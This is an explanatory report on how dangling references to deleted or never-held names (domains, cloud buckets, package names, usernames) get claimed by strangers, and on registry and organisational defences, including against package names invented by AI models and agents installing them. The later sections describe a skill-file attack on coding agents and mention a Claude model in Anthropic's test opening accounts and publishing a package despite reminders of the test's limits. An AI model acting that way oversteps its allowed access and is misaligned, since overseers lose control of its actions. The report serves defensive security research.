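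Two-factor authentication closes part of this gap. Every account active since the start of 2024 has it, so a thief needs more than the mailbox. Accounts idle since before then are the weakest, and they often control old packages that people still install. PyPI also warns that a thief who requests a manual recovery may be able to supply convincing proof from other services, if the same lapsed address can be used to access those accounts too.

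An honest developer who lets a domain lapse may be locked out and need account recovery. PyPI therefore advises anyone whose only email address is on a private domain to add a second address at a large mail provider. No comparable check for lapsed domains is known at GitHub or Hugging Face.

### Reserved and prohibited names

A registry can keep a list of names that nobody may register. This is the only common defence that can block a particular name even if nobody has ever held it, but somebody has to think of the name first.

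PyPI blocks some names in advance for security reasons, and it banned the name of the monitoring package that was hijacked in March 2024. npm instead publishes its own harmless package under the name. One kind of placeholder, the *security-holder*, replaces packages that contained malware. This works well for the names that language models keep suggesting. Churilov found 15 such names on npm with a record of malware, and npm was holding 13 of them. The other two had only been unpublished, and npm's general rule makes an unpublished name available again after a day.

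Microsoft made the largest known use of a prohibited list in early 2024, when it barred the names of the deleted Azure resources that Surana and Gamazo Sanchez had reported. It also searched its own systems, found more dangling names, and archived or deleted some of the repositories that contained them. It changed some Azure services and added a feature to its web app service to protect against this kind of takeover.

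The ban covers only the names in one report, and the clean-up covers only Microsoft's own code. Only the changes to the services could protect other customers' deleted resources, but two years later, in 2026, Silent Push demonstrated that at least some deleted Azure storage names could still be claimed. A list of banned names protects only those names, and it grows only as fast as people report more.

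Such lists confuse honest users. In the older forum thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, someone had found a name that PyPI did not show as taken but still refused to register. Users couldn't look up whether a name was prohibited, and a developer's attempt to add such a lookup had stalled. The secrecy also affects research, since Churilov had to ask PyPI's security team how many of the invented names a stranger could actually register.

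Lists can clash with a registry's rules against squatting. PyPI treats packages that are empty or have no function as squatting and removes them. npm's *Dispute Resolution* forbids publishing a package simply to reserve a name, and GitHub may delete or rename an account whose holder is keeping the name for later. Read literally, these rules cover the defensive registrations by Aikido, JFrog and Holzbauer and colleagues. If a registry removes a protective placeholder and then releases the name, an attacker can register it.

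Enforcement seems lenient in practice. npm doesn't search for squatted packages, and a harmless placeholder on PyPI still directs more than a million downloads a month to the right package. But an owner who registers a name defensively depends on this leniency. A registry could remove the doubt by taking over such names itself, as npm does with names that were used for malware.

### Similarity checks

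PyPI and npm refuse new names that look too much like existing ones. PyPI's filter treats some easily confused characters, such as l and i, as the same, and it can refuse a name that differs from an existing one only by a missing hyphen. The check targets typosquatting, so it stops claims on dangling references only by chance.

Aikido's work on missing npm commands shows this limit. When Eriksen tried to claim the names, npm rejected some because they were too close to existing packages. It accepted the 128 others, including the three that later drew 96,103 downloads. A command's name may have little in common with the name of the package that provides it, so the filter found no similar package name.

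Invented names are somewhat better protected. In April 2026 Churilov gave PyPI's security team the list of names that all five models had invented. The team replied that 41 of them could still be registered under its prohibited names and similarity rules, but didn't say which. The list had 109 PyPI names as first published and 121 according to the stored data, so between 34% and 38% remained open. Some of the listed names were later found not to be inventions. Even if all 41 are among the 88 that remain after that correction, PyPI's rules block more than half of the 88.

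On npm, the security company Socket judged six of the 18 disclosed names unexploitable. Four were in one organisation's scope, one was already the name of a package, and one was an npm placeholder. Socket did not attribute any of the six to the similarity check. The other 12 are all still in the corrected list of 16, so three quarters of npm's shared invented names may be open, compared with less than half of PyPI's. Both assessments date from spring 2026, and Churilov has not repeated them.

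A stricter filter would catch more names, but it would soon start to reject ordinary ones. Of the 104 shared names on both indexes, 81 are within two characters of a registered package, but the indexes are so crowded that the same must be true of many legitimate new names.

Existing filters already block people who have good reasons for wanting a name. In *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, a developer wanted to publish a second package named after the command that the first one installs, so that a tool that looks up packages by command name would find it. PyPI refused because the new name was too similar to that of the developer's own project. This was inconvenient but not dangerous, since the same filter should also stop a stranger from taking the name.

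### Sign-up checks

Sign-up checks make it harder to open the account needed to claim a name. They can't distinguish dangling names from others, and they slow an attacker less when one account can hold many names.

A single account on a package index can hold hundreds of names. Anyone with an email address can open an account on PyPI or npm, and neither index reviews a first upload. JFrog took 66 names in eight days using one account. The sign-up checks delayed the Claude model for most of its run, but they would have delayed it only once, no matter how many packages it published. GitHub usernames are different because each one needs its own account.

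Registries usually tighten these checks after an attack. After a spam campaign created more than 250 accounts, PyPI stopped accepting email addresses from the provider the campaign had used. This also shut out honest developers who used that provider, while the spammers could switch to another. A fee or an identity check would be harder to get around, but every volunteer who wants to publish free software would then have to pay or prove their identity. Fees also don't stop every attacker, since the criminal groups Infoblox describes buy thousands of domains.

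### Scanning and removal after publication

With scanning, anybody can claim a name, and the registry then checks what they publish. This works equally well for deleted, invented and lookalike names. It also doesn't stop honest successors from taking over a name. PyPI's automatic checks led to the removal of the Claude model's package in less than an hour.

The first people or machines to install the package have no such protection. People or machines may already be trying to install a dangling name when someone claims it, so a harmful package may do more damage in its first hour there than it would under a new, unknown name. Scanning also fails when the claimant publishes nothing harmful at first, as with the hijacked monitoring package, which was harmless for its first 13 days.

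PyPI receives too much new material for people to check it all by hand. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026), people created 130,000 projects and published 3.9 million files in 2025, or about 360 projects and 10,700 files a day. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers. They can look only at what automatic checks or outside researchers flag, and a harmless-looking package under a well-chosen name is unlikely to be flagged.

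Removing a malicious package protects anyone who later follows a reference to it only if the registry also blocks the name from being claimed again. Ten of the names that models suggested in Churilov's study had once hosted malware on PyPI, and the public record doesn't show whether PyPI has prohibited those names.

### Whether to retire every released name

The main dispute is whether a registry should ever release a name that somebody has used. Permanent retirement is the strongest protection against reuse, because the registry doesn't have to judge who is claiming the name and the protection doesn't expire. After studying abandoned buckets, watchTowr wanted Amazon to permanently retire all their names. GitHub and PyPI have so far declined to make this a general rule.

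The first argument against retiring a name is that an honest developer may want to reuse it. A developer in the PyPI thread *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?* had built three large projects, including the packaging tool Hatch, under names that earlier owners gave up. Each time, the developer checked that almost nobody was downloading the old package, wrote to the owner, and then hurried to register the name once it was free. A ban on reuse would have prevented all three projects from using those names.

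But these successors needed the owner's consent, not the release of the name. An owner can add the new developer to the project and then leave, so the name is never free. A PyPI administrator gave this advice in *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, where an owner had agreed to hand over a name and deleted the project to do so. The similarity filter then refused the intended successor. If it hadn't, anyone who acted faster could have taken the name. The Hatch developer similarly asked for any limit on deletion to come with a clean way to transfer names.

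Even a new owner who means no harm can cause trouble, because followers of the old name run code they didn't choose. During the debate on PyPI's present policy, Rose (2017) objected in *RFC 2* that installers would suddenly pick up a different project under the old name, perhaps with clashing version numbers, and asked for a limit based on use.

PyPI's rules for abandoned projects now take account of this. PyPI treats a project as abandoned only if its staff have tried at least three times over six weeks to reach the owner and the project has had no release for a year. Someone who wants the name for a different project must also show that the new project already exists and is notable, and that download figures suggest nobody uses the old one. PyPI never reassigns a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach. npm is stricter and doesn't accept requests based on inactivity. It may also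 refuse a valid claim if a transfer would put the package's users at risk.

These precautions don't apply once an owner deletes a project. PyPI requires someone who asks for an abandoned name to prove that it has no followers, but requires no proof from someone who waits for the owner to delete it. The followers face the same risk in both cases, so it is hard to see why the second claimant should be exempt.

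The other objection is that retirement uses up names, and how much this matters depends on the kind of name. Nearly 20% of new registrations under generic domain endings are for names that somebody held before. Retiring all lapsed domains would block these registrations, though most of the buyers are probably honest. JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted names on PyPI in 2024, which equals 14% of the names registered there in 2026. If PyPI retired only the 22,000 that had a real history of use, the share would be under 3%. For storage buckets this hardly matters, since Amazon can now give every account its own supply of names.

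npm has tried a compromise. The notice on npm's *Security holding package* explains that another package formerly used the name, that npm is keeping it to prevent abuse, and that npm will "probably give it to you if you want it". An earlier npm policy put a placeholder in the position of every package whose versions had all been removed. The current deletion rules mention only the 24-hour block.

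For package indexes, this compromise looks better than either extreme. If the index holds deleted names by default, an automated claim can't take one, but a person who has a use for it can still ask for it. These requests should be easier to handle than those for abandoned projects, because the last owner has already given up the name. The PyPI administrator in the thread handled one request out of turn for a similar reason. The requests would still add work for a very small staff, though the amount is hard to predict because no registry has published figures on how many honest people reuse deleted names.

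No form of retirement protects against the use of invented names, because almost none of them ever belonged to a deleted package. The same is true of most of the npm commands in Aikido's study. To protect anyone who follows these references, a registry has to rely on scopes, lists of prohibited names, similarity checks and scanning. Registries could make more use of lists. The 104 shared names made up 42% of all invented mentions in Churilov's study, and prohibiting the few dozen that are still available to register would barely affect honest users. The list would need regular updates as new models replace old ones.

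### Defences and gaps by class

"None known" marks a gap, where none of these registries is known to have such a rule.

| Defence | Domains | Cloud resources | Package names | Usernames | Names never held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired names | None known | Reported names and some deleted web apps | Removed malware; npm also limits deletion | Busy GitHub repositories; none known at Hugging Face | No effect |
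| Holding period | 35 days after deletion | Amazon, for no fixed time | 24 hours on npm; none on PyPI | 90 days after deletion on GitHub; none after renaming | No effect |
| Names tied to one account | Does not apply | New Amazon buckets, if the customer chooses it | npm scopes; none on PyPI | None known | Works inside a scope or account that somebody holds |
| Proof of control | Does not apply | Some providers, for customers' own domains only | Where a name derives from a domain | None known | No effect |
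| Prohibited names | Example names | Azure's reserved words and reported names | PyPI's list and npm's placeholders | None known | Only names that somebody has listed |
| Similarity check | None known | None known | PyPI and npm | None known | Only names close to an existing one |
| Watching mail domains | Does not apply | None known | PyPI, for hijacked accounts | None known | No effect |
| Sign-up checks | Payment and an account | An account | One account can claim many names | One account for each name | Same as for the class |
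| Scanning and removal | Effect not measured | Effect not measured | Fast on PyPI, but after the first installs | Effect not measured | Works for packages once somebody has published |

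## Retiring names and limiting what agents install

Registries can't edit the files that contain dangling references, so much of the work falls to the organisations that give up names and those whose machines follow references to them. An organisation can prevent most of its own cases by deleting its references to a name before giving the name up. Organisations whose machines follow references to other people's names need other safeguards, because they can't control what happens to those names.

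### Listing names and their uses

An organisation needs a list of the domains, DNS records, cloud resources, package names and usernames it holds, and where it uses each one. Silent Push recommends giving every DNS record an owner and a review date, because layoffs and mergers leave records without an owner and rarely prompt a review. Microsoft offers a script that looks for DNS records pointing to missing Azure resources. Whoever runs it needs access to all of the organisation's subscriptions, the separate accounts that hold those resources, because a working resource in a subscription the script can't access could look deleted.

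A search of code, documentation, build scripts and skill files will find the organisation's own references to a resource. It won't find copies elsewhere, but while the resource still works, its access log will show requests from outside.

### The order of deletion

The safest order is to remove the references, then the DNS record, and then the resource. While the resource exists, an overlooked reference still leads to the right file, and the access log shows who is requesting it. Once the requests stop, the organisation can delete the DNS record. Other DNS servers may keep a copy of that record for about a day, so the resource should stay until those copies expire.

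Most of the exposure that Silent Push found came from teams that deleted a storage account, web app or virtual machine and left the record behind.

A log can also show no requests because the script that uses the resource runs only once a quarter. If the organisation switches the resource off for a few months before deleting it, the script will fail while the organisation still holds the name and can turn the resource back on. Registrars stop expired domains from resolving before deleting them for much the same reason.

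An organisation should keep a name for as long as outsiders still send requests to it. An empty bucket costs almost nothing, and a .com domain costs about $10 a year. NIST, the US standards agency, advises keeping retired domains parked for a time so that attackers can't re-register them, according to Help Net Security's *NIST updates its DNS security guidance for the first time*. Traffic is a better guide than a fixed period for deciding when to release a name, since machines were still requesting files from one abandoned bucket after nine years.

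The owner of a package can leave it in place with a notice instead of deleting it. Eriksen also advises people who publish command-line tools to register the tools' obvious aliases.

### Recovering a lost name

When a resource is already gone but live pages or scripts still refer to it, Silent Push advises reclaiming it first and then removing the references and the record. Although the order is different, the aim is still to keep working references from leading to an unclaimed name.

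If a stranger has claimed the resource that a subdomain points to, the organisation can delete its DNS record, which soon cuts the stranger off from the subdomain. It can't do this for a package name or a bucket, so it has to correct its own references, warn the users it knows about, and report the name to the registry, which may be able to block it. It also needs to find out which machines used the name after the stranger claimed it, and replace any passwords or keys those machines may have sent.

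Silent Push also suggests watching public certificate logs for new certificates that the organisation didn't request. This would miss many takeovers, because most hijacked names have no valid certificate.

### Ranking what is left

A large organisation will probably find more dangling references than it can fix at once. Silent Push ranks DNS records by how much they control, with NS records first, then MX records, then CNAME records that point outside the organisation. The US federal agency in its study had one dangling NS record, 10 MX records and 221 CNAME records, so this order also put the smallest groups first.

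What followers do with the answer matters more than the type of record, and can't be inferred from it. A CNAME record for a page that nobody visits is less urgent than a bucket from which a build server downloads a program. References whose followers run what they receive should come first, then those whose followers send passwords or other secrets, then those that people trust for payments or instructions, and finally ordinary links. Within each group, the organisation can start with names that a stranger already holds, then go by how much a name controls and how much traffic it gets.

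### From 200 references to seven names

Suppose the software firm at example.com searches its DNS records, code and documents and finds 200 references to names that nobody on its staff recognises.

| Step | Names dropped | Names left |
|---|---|---|
| Group the 200 references by name | | 70 |
| Drop names that the firm or a known supplier still holds | 38 | 32 |
| Drop names that no stranger can claim | 9 | 23 |
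| Drop names that only lead readers to an ordinary page | 12 | 11 |
| Drop names found only in private files that nothing uses | 4 | 7 |

The firm groups the references because a stranger claims a name, not a reference, so ten copies of one address need only one decision.

Of the 70 names, 41 respond, but the staff drop a name from the list only if they know who holds it. They find 35 of the 41 in the firm's own accounts, and suppliers confirm another three. Nobody knows who holds the remaining three, so they stay on the list.

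The nine names that no stranger can claim include buckets tied to the firm's account and subdomains at a provider that requires proof of control. Those references are still broken, but the firm can fix them later. It can also wait to fix references to the 12 names that only lead to old articles and event pages. A name that led to a page with payment details or a download would have stayed on the list.

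The last cut works only for private files. If the four names had appeared in public code, the firm couldn't have known who had copied it.

The top item on the final list is a package in the firm's build script. The package index shows that somebody first published it last spring, years after the firm wrote the script, so the firm may already be running a stranger's code. The second item is the deleted bucket from which customers' scripts download the installer. The other five are DNS records: one NS, one MX, and three CNAMEs for subdomains that share login cookies with the main site.

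The firm can remove the package from its script, reclaim the bucket and delete the five records in an afternoon, but it will need longer to find out what the package did.

### Lock files, mirrors and missing tools

A lock file lists the exact version and usually the hash of every package in a project. If a stranger takes over one of the names, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match its recorded hash, and the stranger's new versions don't reach the project until somebody updates the lock file. But if the stranger already held the name at the first installation, the lock file will keep reinstalling the stranger's package.

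*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026, using a script that named a package but no version. When a reviewer looked at the script, the package was harmless or didn't exist. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it on the next run even though none of the skill's own files had changed. Pinning the version in a lock file would prevent this with almost no effort. It would also expose a missing package, because nobody can record the hash of a file that doesn't exist.

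A private mirror is a server where a company keeps its own copies of packages. If the company's machines can install only from the mirror, they keep getting the old copy after an owner deletes a package and a stranger takes its name. A mirror that copies everything automatically offers much less protection. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors of PyPI.

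An approved list blocks every package that isn't on it, so it is the strongest control against invented names. But someone has to decide each request, and a reviewer who only checks that a package exists may approve one that a stranger registered. The list should also specify versions, because an approved package can change owners.

Eriksen recommends running npx with the --no-install option, which makes it fail if a tool isn't already installed. Developers can then add the tool to the project under its correct package name, so the lock file covers it. This doesn't help anyone who looks up the tool and picks the wrong package.

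### Waiting times

A waiting time makes an installer ignore recently published versions, such as those from the last seven days, which gives scanners and other users time to find malware. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen passwords or publishing tokens. The median release was online for 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

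Those attackers hijacked packages that people already used, some of them extremely popular, so somebody was likely to notice. Malware under a claimed name may last longer. The hijacked ctx package stayed on PyPI for ten days, so a seven-day wait would still have allowed installs during the last three. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole Amazon credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It remained on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical waiting period.

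The wait starts again with each version, so a stranger can't get around it by publishing something harmless first. Scanners caught the hijacked monitoring package on the day it turned malicious, so a one-day wait would probably have been enough.

pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a default one-day wait before this JavaScript package manager installs a new release. Santos-Grueiro points out that the default still allows a younger release if no suitable older one exists. It therefore gives no protection when a stranger has just claimed a name that nobody held before, because every release under that name is new. Users who set the waiting time themselves, even to one day, get a strict wait without this exception.

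npm's waiting time is off until the user sets it, according to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages automatically, now waits three days by default but exempts security fixes, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). The same survey found no finished feature of this kind in the standard package managers for Go and PHP.

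Before the Dependabot default changed, few projects had chosen to wait before updating. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories, about 9%, had adopted the cooldown feature in its first ten months, usually with a seven-day wait. A warning from an automatic checker had prompted more than half of the adoptions whose only known motive was security, so changing the default will probably lead more projects to wait than advising them to.

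*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others to install the package first and discover the problem. The objection is fair when victims are the ones who report the malware, but weaker when security companies' scanners find it, since the scanners install new packages whether or not anyone else waits.

### Why checking that a name exists is not enough

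Installing a package that doesn't exist fails anyway. A check that only confirms the package exists therefore blocks installations that would have done no harm, and approves the package as soon as a stranger publishes it. The check is useful earlier, when someone is writing the instructions and can still correct the name.

*Slopsquatting*, by the security company TrendAI, warns that simple PyPI lookups give "a false sense of security". In TrendAI's tests, coding agents invented about half as many package names as plain models. An agent connected to live lookups invented the fewest, but it still invented some. TrendAI ran the agents on only ten tasks, which it chose because plain models had the most trouble with them.

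Raj and Sahu got code without flagged names for 228 of 300 prompts by using their filter with retries and a larger backup model. A simple rule based on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub did as well as their trained classifier. The publisher supplies both details, so neither proves who the publisher is.

Bagmar and Saraf built a broader check that stops an agent's install command before it runs and looks at the package's name, age and source, among other things. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they designed it for, and wrongly flagged only five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. It missed a case in which an error message recommended a real but unrelated package. All the agents they tested refused that package without help, so the check and the agent's own judgement complement each other. The check covers only one kind of install command, and nobody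 has tested it against attackers who know how it works.

### What agents check without enforcement

Projects can publish proof of where their software comes from, such as a signature or a signed record of how they built it. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, added such material to copies of six research projects and asked AI assistants to install them. Before deciding whether to install, the assistants opened any of this material in only nine of 1,920 trials with three models, all nine with Claude Sonnet 5. They never ran a command to verify it. Claude Fable 5, which cost about ten times as much per trial, opened none in 50 further trials. The assistants were installing from a local copy without internet access, which may have given them less reason for suspicion than a package from a public index would.

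In half of the main trials, the assistant had to request approval for each command. A script granted all 4,498 requests, and the assistants were no more careful than in the trials without this step. Shan didn't test what happens when a person refuses.

Instructions work better, but only for the danger they mention. When Bagmar and Saraf told agents to examine where packages came from, the agents detected a hidden source 93% of the time, up from 0%, but they still installed a version with a known security flaw every time. An instruction to check versions raised detection of that flaw from two runs in ten to all ten. Asking for a security review after the installation also exposed a malicious package in all ten runs, but its code had already executed.

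### Limits on what agents may do

An organisation that lets agents install software has to enforce its limits in the program that runs the agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that coding agents already rely mainly on access controls and human approval, and have only partial monitoring.

Eriksen recommends reviewing skill files as code, because agents run the commands in them. A reviewer needs to check who publishes each package, which apparently nobody did for react-codeshift, and check that the file pins the package's version.

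TrendAI recommends installing packages in a disposable container that can contact only approved registries. If the container holds no passwords or keys, a stranger's code can't steal any from it. But an approved public registry still carries strangers' packages, so the container works best with a private mirror. The agent's access should also be read-only, so that it can download from PyPI but can't publish there under a name it finds in a document.

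Human approval is most useful for rare actions. Shan's assistants made nearly five requests per trial, mostly for routine commands, and people who see many requests like these tend to accept them out of habit. Most work rarely involves registering a domain, publishing a package or opening an account, so a person has time to consider each request. In Anthropic's test, an enforced approval step for new accounts would have alerted someone the first time the Claude model tried to open one. A written instruction would have been less reliable, because reminders about the limits of the test lost much of their effect within a few turns.

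Deleting or releasing a name should require approval too. An agent that cleans up a cloud account to save money can leave dangling references as easily as an employee can.

### Defensive registration by researchers

As long as a researcher keeps a dangling name registered, attackers can't use it. An empty package under one of the 128 npm names that Eriksen describes was downloaded 3,994 times in a single week. But Eriksen estimates that thousands of missing names remain, and registering a name doesn't correct the instructions that contain it.

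The legal position is less clear. Silent Push chose organisations whose programmes for reporting security flaws offer researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action if they follow the rules. Silent Push says the promise covered passive testing. Taking over a subdomain and putting up a page is hard to call passive, although the company says it first assessed whether the four organisations were willing to be tested. An organisation's promise also doesn't bind the cloud provider or the people whose requests reach the researcher's server.

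Those requests can contain passwords, so a researcher should record as little as possible and return nothing that a machine could run. Even a well-meant claim can do damage, for example by breaking a GitHub redirect that still works. The researcher also has to keep the name long term, because letting it lapse after publicising it could leave systems that still use it worse off than before. watchTowr dealt with this by handing its domains to a non-profit group and most of its buckets to Amazon.

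### Publishing findings without listing free names

Eriksen published names only after registering them, so readers could search their own code for the names but attackers could not claim them. The article doesn't list the thousands that remain. Silent Push reported the exposed records to the four affected organisations and did not name them publicly. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reported 219 malicious packages and released no details of them until PyPI had removed them.

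Withholding a name also means that people whose scripts depend on it aren't warned. The registry can protect them by blocking the name, without publishing anything, so researchers should usually send it the list first. Private lists can still leak, as Churilov's did. A researcher can limit the damage by registering the names with the most traffic before sharing the list.
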